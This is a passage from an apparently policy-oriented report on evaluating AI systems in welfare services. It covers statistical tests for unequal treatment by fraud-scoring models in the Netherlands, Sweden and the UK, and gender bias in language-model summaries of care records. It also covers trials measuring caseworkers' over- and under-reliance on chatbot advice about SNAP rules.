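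In 956 pairs the two replies are equally good or equally bad, so they reveal nothing about a difference. Only the other 44 count. If the group made no difference, each of those would be as likely to go against A as against B, like 44 tosses of a coin, and about 22 would go each way. Here 30 went against A and 14 against B. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, squares the gap and divides it by the number of pairs that differ:

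(30 − 14)² ÷ (30 + 14) = 256 ÷ 44 ≈ 5.8

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 5 percent of the time, and a value of 5.8 or more about 1.6 percent of the time. The agency therefore has fairly strong evidence that the system serves group A worse.

Pairing the cases makes unequal treatment easier to detect. The replies to A were faulty 80 times and the replies to B 64 times. If those figures had come from 1,000 real people in each group, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The agency would need roughly 4,000 graded cases per group for a good chance of detecting a gap of that size.

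The size of the difference is separate from its statistical strength. The difference here is 1.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 0.3 to 2.9. If 50,000 people from group A use the system each year, they receive about 800 extra faulty replies, and perhaps as many as 1,450.

The test can't show that the system is good for either group, since 50 pairs were faulty both times. It also can't show how real members of group A fare, because they may ask about different things or describe them differently, and swapping a name captures neither difference. A result below 3.84 does not prove equal treatment. With only 100 questions, the same system would probably produce about three pairs against A and one against B, too few to support a conclusion.

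A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so some of the 44 pairs would have differed even if the attribute had no effect. The agency can estimate how many by sending one version of each pair through the system twice. An agency that tests 20 attributes should also expect about one of them to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level by chance, so it should repeat any surprising result on new questions. It should also read all 44 pairs, which takes an afternoon, because some faults do far more harm than others.

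### What pairing revealed in Rotterdam

The best evidence on testing for unequal treatment of groups in welfare comes from older machine-learning models that score people for fraud risk. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used such a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients based on 315 facts about each person, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model after nearly two years of requests, along with the training data, which the city had disclosed by accident.

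The journalists made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. People were 1.25 times as likely to cross the high-risk line when listed as women. In the real records, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changing only gender raised the average score by almost 0.02. Other differences between the women and men in the data had offset about half of this increase.

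Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. When the journalists changed only whether someone had children, the figure for people with one child fell to 1.09. Most of the gap came from other facts that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. Both figures matter to an agency because a parent faces the extra investigation whatever its cause.

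Language had a larger effect. When the journalists listed everyone as speaking poor Dutch, people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as when everyone was listed as speaking it well. Some of the invented people were implausible, such as a person over 60 with a small child, and the training data contained only 52 people under 27. The journalists lacked the investigation results, so they couldn't tell whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men.

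The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50 percent better than picking people at random. Random checks found rule breaches in about 21 percent of recipients, so roughly two in three of the people the model picked had probably broken no rules.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the model's variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and it agreed that Dutch language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The software included a script for checking whether some groups were over-represented, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

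### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam tried much harder. Its Smart Check model was meant to choose which welfare applications to investigate, in place of caseworkers, and to flag fewer people more accurately. It used 15 facts, such as a person's assets and earlier claims, and deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

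Before using the model on live claims, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality out of the model's inputs did not prevent the disparity between nationalities, because other inputs can vary with nationality.

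The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. They were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose past applications had deserved investigation, and more weight to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. When they retrained the model, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. But Amsterdam had not checked for bias against parents, and Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the results with the city's help, found that the model's existing bias against full-time parents had grown.

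In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was about as successful at finding real problems.

The extra investigations probably happened because the model's threshold was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and one man in ten was wrongly flagged, a 22 percent gap would arise by chance about one time in six. If three men in ten were wrongly flagged, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

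Staff wanted another year to refine the model. In November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot, and later said that he would have found the bias very difficult to justify. The project had cost about €535,000, and the city had hoped it would save €2.4 million a year. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. It has postponed a promised report on that bias several times. Stopping the pilot was reasonable, since the model was no more accurate than the caseworkers. But dropping a biased model doesn't end unequal treatment if the people who take over are biased too.

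### Why fairness measures conflict

A model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of Smart Check:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
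| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but unfair to Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The conflict arises because the two groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group's applications that deserve investigation. The figures in the table imply that investigators found this share to be about 60 percent for non-Dutch applications and 47 percent for Dutch ones. A model would work equally well for both groups in two respects if, in each group, it found 60 percent of the applications that deserve investigation and two-thirds of its flags were correct.

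| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with problems | 600 | 470 |
| Problems found (60 percent) | 360 | 282 |
| Total flags, if two-thirds are right | 540 | 423 |
| Wrong flags | 180 | 141 |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate | 400 | 530 |
| Their chance of a wrong flag | 45% | 27% |

A non-Dutch applicant who has done nothing wrong is far more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one, although the model works equally well for both groups on the two chosen measures. The agency could close that gap only by missing more problems among non-Dutch applicants or by making more of its flags on Dutch applicants wrong. A model that makes fewer mistakes can narrow every gap at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it writes that improving one measure invariably worsens another. But as long as base rates differ and the model still makes mistakes, it can't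 close all of the gaps.

The base rates are doubtful because they rest on investigators' judgements, and Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. If investigators were stricter with foreigners, part of the difference between 60 and 47 percent reflects past bias that the new model learned.

An agency has to choose a measure of unequal treatment and defend the choice. Amsterdam chose to compare the share of each group wrongly flagged for investigation, because an investigation can involve a home visit or a request for bank statements, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. For a chatbot or a drafting tool, the most serious mistake is usually telling someone who qualifies that they don't, so the agency should compare how often this happens to eligible people in each group. It should choose its measure before it sees the results, and publish the results for the other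 measures too. Otherwise it can pick whichever one makes the system look fair.

### Agencies that set their own test

Sweden's social insurance agency pays parents who stay home with a sick child, and it used a model to choose which of them to check. In 2018 an independent supervisory body concluded that the model failed on equal treatment. The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned the method. It also refused to give journalists the data, so they requested the same dataset from the supervisory body and got it.

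The data covered 6,129 people checked in 2017, 5,082 selected by the model and 1,047 picked at random by the agency. The random sample makes the audit unusually strong because it shows how often people in each group make mistakes when nobody has singled them out. Women made no more mistakes than men but were more than 1.5 times as likely to be selected, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. Among parents who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Swedish background. The ratio was more than three for people without a degree and for people with below-median incomes.

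Some of these groups did better by another measure. When the model flagged someone with a foreign background, it was 1.2 times as likely to be right as when it flagged someone with a Swedish background. An agency that reported only this figure could say that the model worked better for immigrants.

The agency later designed its own fairness test. A group passes the first step if its share of the people selected is more than half and less than double its share of the random sample, and the two shares differ by no more than 30 percentage points. If 60 percent of applicants were women, the model could select 79 women for every 21 men and still pass. A group that passes this step skips the second, which compares its share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes found. When the journalists applied the test to the 2017 data, people with a university degree failed the first step, but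 every group passed the second, so the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected for investigation more often was no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. But the investigation itself can delay money that a family needs.

The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. In September the agency told IMY that the model had been out of use for just over a month, and IMY closed the case. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had stopped using the model to check whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it absence data, which should show fairly accurately whether a parent was at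 work. Direct records like these are usually better evidence than a guess based on the kind of person who is claiming.

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its scoring model for bias. Campaigners are taking the fund to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people on low incomes and people with disabilities. Without an audit, the fund can't respond with its own figures on bias.

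### The UK's Universal Credit advances model

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance, a repayable sum to live on until their first regular payment. Since 2021 DWP has used a model to refer possibly fraudulent requests to staff, who approve or refuse them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred each group's requests and how often those referrals were correct. A figure of 1 means the group's rate was the same as the comparison group's. The comparison group is people aged 35 to 44 for the age rows and UK nationals for the last row.

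| Group | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The figure of 49 is striking but concerns only 0.1 percent of the requests, and few people over 66 can claim Universal Credit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying, because the model referred them nearly three times as often and those referrals were correct much less often. DWP accepts that the model is not working as well as it would expect for older groups.

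DWP points out that referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to end in refusal as referrals of UK nationals, as in the Swedish case. If the model refers one group 2.27 times as often and the same share of its referrals is correct for both groups, it also wrongly refers that group at least 2.27 times as often.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. It argued mainly that a person always makes the decision and that approved requests are usually delayed by only one day. The department also has safeguards worth copying. Staff don't know whether the model selected a request, and they receive a random sample of low-risk requests alongside the high-risk ones. The random sample lets the department measure what the model misses, and it found the model 2.9 times as good as random selection at finding fraud.

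In every row of the table, the assessment counts a referral as correct whenever staff refused the advance, so if staff wrongly refuse one group more often, the model looks more accurate for that group. An agency can check for this by having a second official, who doesn't know the first decision, review a sample of refusals.

Whether the disparity is worth accepting also depends on how much the model achieves. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports, citing a letter to MPs, that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. In 2024–25 alone, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

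In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model after being assured that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Like Amsterdam's model, it reportedly left out nationality, but that assurance covers only the model's inputs and doesn't explain the 2.27 figure.

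Parliament has had little more success getting figures. In October an MP asked for the number of claims AI had referred for fraud investigation, and the rates by characteristics protected under the Equality Act, such as race, sex, age and disability. Lilian Greenwood answered for the department that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true if a review doesn't count as a fraud investigation, but the two may feel the same to a claimant who has to send in months of bank statements.

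### Language models and the wording of records

Unequal treatment is harder to detect in a language model's text than in a fraud model's score, because it can lie in what the text leaves out. Rickman (2025), of the London School of Economics, tested for this using the care records of 617 older people from a London council. He made a copy of each record with the gender swapped and had four models summarise both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and T5 and BART, both from 2019.

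*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* compared the summaries that language models wrote from male and female versions of the same care records. Llama 3 treated the two versions alike, but Gemma mentioned physical and mental health problems more often, and in more direct language, when the record was about a man. LSE describes the study as the first to measure gender bias in language models' summaries of real care records.

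The study covered social care and did not follow anyone's benefit award, but the same kind of difference could affect benefits. Disability benefits depend on what a person can't do. If a summary says that a woman "manages at home" where a man's says that he can't wash without help, an official who reads only the summary may give her less. Both statements could be true, so a check for false statements would miss the difference. A grader needs a list of the facts that matter to the claim and should count how many appear in each version.

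The result also shows that an agency can't rely on somebody else's test, since two models of the same generation behaved differently on the same records. Both models are also now old. DWP's letter scanner uses BART, but to sort letters rather than summarise them, so Rickman's results don't transfer. The department would have to run a paired test on the scanner's flags.

Gender is one of the easier attributes to swap. Others need more care, and in benefits work some of them change the right answer.

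- **Names.** A name suggests class and age as well as ethnicity. Use several names for each group, or the test may measure a reaction to one name.
- **Dialect.** Ask people who speak the dialect to rewrite the questions, and have someone else check that the facts survived. Misspellings deserve a separate test, because any group can make them.
- **Language.** A bilingual expert should grade the reply in the language the claimant would read. Translating it back into English first can repair its mistakes.
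- **Disability.** SNAP's federal asset limit is higher for a household with a disabled member, so a system that gave both versions the same answer would often be wrong. Use questions where the rule is the same for everyone, such as how to replace a lost card, and test separately whether the system applies the special rules.

Age poses the same difficulty as disability, and so does gender where pregnancy affects entitlement. For each question, the expert who writes the rubric should mark whether the swap ought to change the answer.

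An agency that lacks the time to test everything should start with language, dialect and disability, since these affect what claimants write. A system may fail to recognise that "my nerves are bad" describes a health condition, and a test that only changes the claimant's name would not detect this.

### Holding the data that the tests need

A paired test needs no sensitive information about real people, because the agency invents the attributes. This is a large practical advantage over measuring error rates by group, which requires records of group membership that often don't exist.

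DWP asks Universal Credit claimants about their ethnicity and other characteristics, but the questions are optional, and it uses the answers only if at least 70 percent of people respond. Too few of the claimants referred by the advances model had answered, so the department could test only one protected characteristic, age, which it takes from the date of birth on the claim. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The 70 percent rule has a sound purpose, since people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But if a department does no other testing, it can use a model for years without knowing whether it treats Black and white claimants alike.

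Testing is difficult partly because the GDPR generally forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Age, sex and nationality are not on that list, which may be why audits often cover only those. One exception, in the EU's AI Act, lets the provider of a high-risk system use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, such as invented records, would not be enough and the provider deletes the sensitive data afterwards. British data protection law has a condition that allows processing to monitor equality of treatment. An agency's lawyer can therefore usually find a legal basis, but has to write it down before anyone collects the data.

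Claimants may refuse to state their ethnicity, and after the Dutch childcare scandal foreign parents have good reason to be wary of a benefits office that asks. One option is to survey a sample of claimants after their claims are decided, keep the replies with a statistics team that has no role in claims, and give project staff only totals.

Outside auditors face the same restrictions. Amsterdam could not lawfully give Lighthouse Reports its applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic groups. The arrangement was slow and relied on trust, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Sweden's supervisory body released individual cases without names, but in five separate versions of the data, one for each characteristic, that nobody could link. The journalists could therefore study women and people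 with a foreign background, but not women with a foreign background, who may have fared worst.

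## Testing advice given to caseworkers

The tests described so far measure the quality of what a system writes. When a caseworker passes on the system's advice, the claimant hears only what the caseworker accepted. Caseworkers ignore some good advice and repeat some bad advice, so an agency has to test the caseworker and the system together.

### Why a chatbot's score doesn't predict a caseworker's

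Three numbers determine a caseworker's accuracy with a chatbot: the share of the chatbot's suggestions that are right (*a*), and how often the caseworker answers correctly after a right suggestion (*r*) and after a wrong one (*w*).

caseworker's accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Testing the model alone measures only how often its advice is right. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 percent of the time. A caseworker who answers correctly 95 percent of the time when the chatbot is right, and 50 percent of the time when it is wrong, will score about 90 percent overall. With the same chatbot, a caseworker whose rates are 70 percent and 20 percent will score 65 percent.

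People who type their own questions add another source of error. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a test of 1,298 members of the public on ten medical scenarios, in which some participants used a language model. Such models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But when the researchers read 30 of the conversations, they found that people often gave the model incomplete or wrong facts and that the models sometimes replied with misleading information, according to Nature Asia (2026). They concluded that neither standard tests nor simulated users predict these problems, which is a reason not to rely only on the simulated claimants described earlier.

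### The Los Angeles trial

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured *r* and *w* for SNAP advice. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims, and they had about four years' experience on average. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions on California's SNAP rules and was told not to look anything up. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer to each question, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it.

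The team had produced the suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini rather than running a live chatbot. SNAP auditors helped pick the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and, for 35 of the 89 questions in the study, the most plausible incorrect one. The researchers could therefore set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 24 correct suggestions out of 45 (53 percent) to all 45. Because they set the accuracy themselves, the results should stay useful as models improve.

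The topics came from federal records of the mistakes that state agencies make in SNAP cases, so the questions were harder than those caseworkers normally face. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid only if the client is over 60 or disabled.

| Suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
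| No suggestions | 31 | 49.0% | |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% | 27 points |

The suggestions helped most on hard questions. Without them, caseworkers got 22 percent of these right, about what they would get by guessing. Those who saw only correct suggestions got 65 percent right, so they still got about a third wrong with the right answer on the screen. The typical caseworker took about as long per question with suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds).

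### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong suggestions, and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones. The trial's results on the 35 questions that had both kinds of suggestion allow a fair comparison:

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
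| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Over-reliance reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have got right on their own. A wrong suggestion cut their accuracy from 75 to about 30 percent, a relative fall of 60 percent. Among the 79 caseworkers who passed an attention check, the relative fall was 70 percent. Gosciak and colleagues' summary of the fall as "two-thirds" is fair, but it is based on four questions.

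This estimate is probably also somewhat too high. The researchers labelled questions easy or hard according to how the 31 caseworkers without suggestions had done, with an average of about 16 answers per question. Some questions will have been labelled easy because the few people who answered them were lucky, which exaggerates the harm on easy questions. The gains on hard questions will also be exaggerated, because some were labelled hard only through bad luck.

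Four questions had answers that depended on the client's circumstances, like the one about medical travel. Caseworkers answered these correctly 33 percent of the time without help and 7 percent after a wrong suggestion. A chatbot can easily make this kind of wrong suggestion by stating the general rule and overlooking the client's age.

Under-reliance was also common. Each question had only one right answer, so anyone who answered incorrectly after a correct suggestion must have rejected it. This happened 27 percent of the time.

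Both problems probably arose because caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. If caseworkers either adopted a suggestion or answered as they would have alone, they must have adopted about 56 percent of the right suggestions to reach 72.9 percent accuracy, and about 51 percent of the wrong ones to fall to 18.5 percent.

When asked afterwards how many suggestions had been right, the caseworkers guessed 76 percent on average, and their guesses had almost no relation to the true figure (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). They agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones. Those who accepted most of the early suggestions tended to keep accepting later ones.

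Telling staff to trust the chatbot more would therefore reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. It might still raise average accuracy, because staff who always copied a chatbot that was right 85 percent of the time would be more accurate than the trial's caseworkers ever were. But every chatbot mistake would then reach a claimant, including mistakes on matters the caseworker knew well. It is safer to give staff something to check the suggestions against, which the trial didn't do.

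### Why the gains level off

In the trial, caseworkers answered correctly 54 percentage points more often when the chatbot's suggestion was right than when it was wrong. By the formula above, each extra point of chatbot accuracy should therefore raise caseworker accuracy by only about half a point. Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers would answer only 73 percent of the 35 questions correctly, because they reject so many right suggestions.

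Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and place its start at a chatbot accuracy of around 80 percent. Each extra point of chatbot accuracy added about 0.7 points to the caseworkers' accuracy between the worst and middle groups in the first table, but only about 0.3 between the middle and best groups. The middle group had only 17 people, and the three-point difference between it and the best group could be chance, so the apparent flattening may not be real. A straight line that rises more slowly than the chatbot's accuracy would fit the results nearly as well.

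A better chatbot may still be worth paying for when an agency's current one is already right 80 percent of the time. Raising accuracy from 85 to 95 percent cuts wrong suggestions from 15 in every 100 to five, and wrong suggestions mislead staff who would otherwise have been right.

### What a chatbot that is right 85 percent of the time would do

An accuracy of 85% is realistic, because a caseworker chatbot from Nava, a company that builds software for government services, got that score on the trial's multiple-choice questions. The trial's figures can be applied to this chatbot because the effect of a suggestion didn't depend on how accurate the other suggestions shown to the caseworker were.

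On 100 questions like the 35 in the table, caseworkers would get 38 right alone. With the chatbot, they would see 85 right suggestions and answer 62 of those questions correctly (85 × 0.729). They would also see 15 wrong suggestions and answer about three of those questions correctly (15 × 0.185). The total would be 65, a gain of 27, because the right suggestions add about 30 correct answers and the wrong ones take away about three.

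These questions were harder than the rest of the test, so the gain across all questions would be smaller. Across the whole test, right suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 29.7 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30.5, so a chatbot that is right 85 percent of the time would raise it by 0.85 × 29.7 − 0.15 × 30.5 ≈ 21 points. Gosciak and colleagues also fitted a line to each caseworker's total score, which gives the same gain at 85 percent chatbot accuracy. Such a chatbot would therefore probably raise caseworkers' accuracy from 49 to about 70 percent under the trial's conditions.

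The average hides a large difference between easy and hard questions:

| Questions | Alone | With an 85% chatbot | Chatbot accuracy needed to do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 77.0% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 70.6% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 59.5% | 17% |

On easy questions, the chatbot raises staff accuracy by only two percentage points. In every 100 answers, it changes about nine from wrong to right and about seven from right to wrong. If the chatbot's own accuracy on easy questions fell below about 81 percent, staff would do better without it. The exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on those four questions.

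If the seven newly wrong answers are that eligible people don't qualify, and the nine newly right ones are about which form to use, the chatbot does net harm on easy questions. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. That would protect claimants on easy questions, but without help the caseworkers in the trial did no better than chance on hard ones. Sending hard eligibility questions to specialists would be better, if the agency has enough of them.

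### How far the results apply

Several features of the trial probably made the chatbot look better than it would in an office. The questions were multiple choice, unlike real ones, and when the researchers gave Nava's chatbot the same questions without the options, its score fell from 85 to 76 percent. The caseworkers also didn't have to write the questions themselves, and experts picked the best correct suggestions they could.

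The comparison group was also at a disadvantage. Nearly half of the participants normally use Google more than once a day at work, but they were asked not to during the trial. Their accuracy in the office is probably higher than 49 percent, which would leave less room for a chatbot to improve it. Researchers at the University of Delaware made a fairer comparison by testing a live chatbot on questions about disability services. Half of their 334 participants used the chatbot and half searched the original documents. The chatbot users answered more accurately, so part of the benefit seems to remain when the other group can look things up.

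Some features of the study may have made the chatbot look worse. Its suggestions came without sources, so a caseworker who doubted one had no way to check it. About 37 percent of the participants failed the attention check, but their results were similar to everyone else's. On average, the caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their day-to-day work, and a chatbot may help less with familiar questions.

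The results shouldn't be applied to adjudicators, who usually know SNAP better than these caseworkers, have the case file in front of them and work from drafts, which the next section covers. The trial also didn't measure whether any claimant got more benefits.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Experiments in other fields suggest that how much a model's help improves people's accuracy depends on what they are shown. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factual, with several kinds of help from a model. Their accuracy rose significantly when they saw the search results and evidence the model had found. Showing them the model's judgement and confidence made no significant difference. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised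 their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong.

Over-reliance isn't always as bad as in the Los Angeles trial. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases, reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the gains from its correct recommendations outweighed the losses from the wrong ones. One likely reason is that people reviewing a file can check a recommendation against the documents.

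Gosciak and colleagues recommend quoting the policy word for word beside the chatbot's answer, and are studying whether this makes caseworkers more accurate. They are less hopeful about warning labels, because earlier research found little evidence that labels work and some risk that they also reduce trust in correct answers. An agency should test its chatbot with and without quotations before assuming they solve the problem.

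### Nava's pilot and the "40 percent" gain

Nava tested its chatbot in live use in Los Angeles County in 2025. The chatbot answers questions about benefit programs and tax credits from vetted documents and is instructed to abstain when they lack the answer. It quotes its sources below each answer. The model picks out the paragraphs it used, and ordinary software copies their text, so the model can't invent a quotation (Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*).

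*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65 percent of them, or roughly 40 people, used the chatbot, and they sent an average of 14 questions each, about one a week. Use fell over time. It was higher at sites where managers kept encouraging it and colleagues helped each other, and at offices that see many new clients quickly.

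Light use is common with such tools. The General Services Administration, which manages US government buildings and purchasing, found that the typical user of its chatbot sent six prompts in the first five weeks (GSA).

Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives reasons why caseworkers stopped using the tool. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, preferred official websites, or worried that the rules were out of date and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. The chatbot also couldn't list local shelters or hotlines. An agency could add update dates and local information fairly cheaply.

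Chen and colleagues report that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy "by an average of 40%". This figure almost certainly comes from the randomised trial and not the pilot, because the trial was the part of the evaluation that measured accuracy, and ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* links the figure to the trial's 125 caseworkers. Nava's *New year, new challenges* (2026) reports "an estimated 42% relative increase". Among the caseworkers who passed the attention check, accuracy rose from 50.4 to 71.8 percent, a relative increase of 42 percent. Among all 125, the relative increase was 44 percent.

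The "40%" improvement is a relative gain, equal to about 21 percentage points. A manager who reads it as 40 points would expect caseworkers to get nearly 90 percent of answers right, but they averaged 70 percent with suggestions in the trial. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* makes the figure harder to interpret by attributing it to the trial and the pilot together.

The figure has some basis as an estimate for Nava's own chatbot, because the suggestions in the trial were right about 86 percent of the time on average and the chatbot scored 85 percent on the same questions. The chatbot scored 76 percent without answer options, and at that accuracy the trial's fitted line gives a gain of about 16 points, or 32 percent.

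The published trial gives weaker support to Nava's claim that the chatbot helps newer staff most, since years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy.

Caseworkers asked the chatbot roughly 550 questions during the pilot. If the 21-point gain held in the office, they would have answered about 115 more of these correctly than they would have alone. An agency that wants a larger effect may gain more by getting staff to use the chatbot on hard questions than by making it a few points more accurate.

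### Running such a test

An agency can copy most of the trial's design at modest cost, and fix some of its weaknesses.

1. Collect about 90 questions, starting with the mistakes that the agency's own quality reviews find most often. Have two experts confirm each answer. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues' *SNAP_scenarios* offers 500 of the benchmark's questions to agencies and researchers who share their contact details, and marks those whose answer depends on the state. The team holds back another 270 in case models have seen the first set in training. Experts should check the answers again, since federal rules changed in 2025.

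2. Run the agency's own chatbot on the questions several times and save its replies. For each question, pick a typical right reply and, where there is one, a typical wrong reply. If the agency uses the best right replies, as the trial did, it will overestimate the benefit.

3. Randomly divide the staff into three groups. The first works without the chatbot but with the manuals and websites it normally uses, which the trial left out. The second sees the saved replies, with their quotations, at the accuracy the chatbot really has. The third uses the live chatbot and types its own questions. The gap between the last two groups shows how much accuracy is lost when staff have to phrase the question.

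4. Check that enough people will take part. Gosciak and colleagues simulated their trial beforehand and concluded that they needed about 120 people. A smaller agency can have each person answer some questions with suggestions and some without, in random order, so that everyone serves as their own comparison. With 40 people who each see six wrong replies, it would have 240 answers with which to measure over-reliance, enough for a margin of roughly five points either way, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

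5. Spread the wrong replies through the test and across easy and hard questions. Label the difficulty before the test, or use a separate group of staff to set it, to avoid the distortion in the trial's easy and hard groups.

6. Report accuracy separately for right suggestions, wrong suggestions and none, and for each topic. Then work out the chatbot accuracy needed to do no harm on each topic, as in the table above, and switch the chatbot off for topics where it falls short. The agency should count answers that would have cost a claimant money separately from the rest.

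7. Afterwards, tell every participant which suggestions were wrong and what the right answers are. Otherwise, some of them will repeat the wrong rule to a claimant the next day.

8. Repeat the test on a smaller scale after a few months of live use, when staff have formed habits. Somebody who has seen 50 good answers in a row may check the next one less carefully, and a single 45-question sitting is too short to measure that.

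## Testing help with case files and decisions

When a caseworker passes on bad advice, the mistake may end with that conversation, but a mistake in a file summary, a set of questions to the parties or a draft ruling enters the official record, where the next official and any appeal body are likely to take it as fact. A useful test of a tool that helps write these documents compares what officials file with its help and what they would have filed without it. Colorado's labor department has taken part in a test like this.

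### The Colorado trial

The trial tested the tool that Magesh and colleagues built with the department to draft adjudicators' questions in disputed unemployment claims. Poor questions lead to another round of letters and a longer wait for benefits.

Claimants' records could not leave the department's secure computing environment, so the team used an open model small enough to run there, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They trained it further on 46,000 examples from claims handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. The old records held the questions but not the instructions that would have produced them, so larger models wrote the instructions, and one also tidied the wording of the questions. The tool therefore imitates these adjudicators, including by leaving out any questions they habitually forget to ask.

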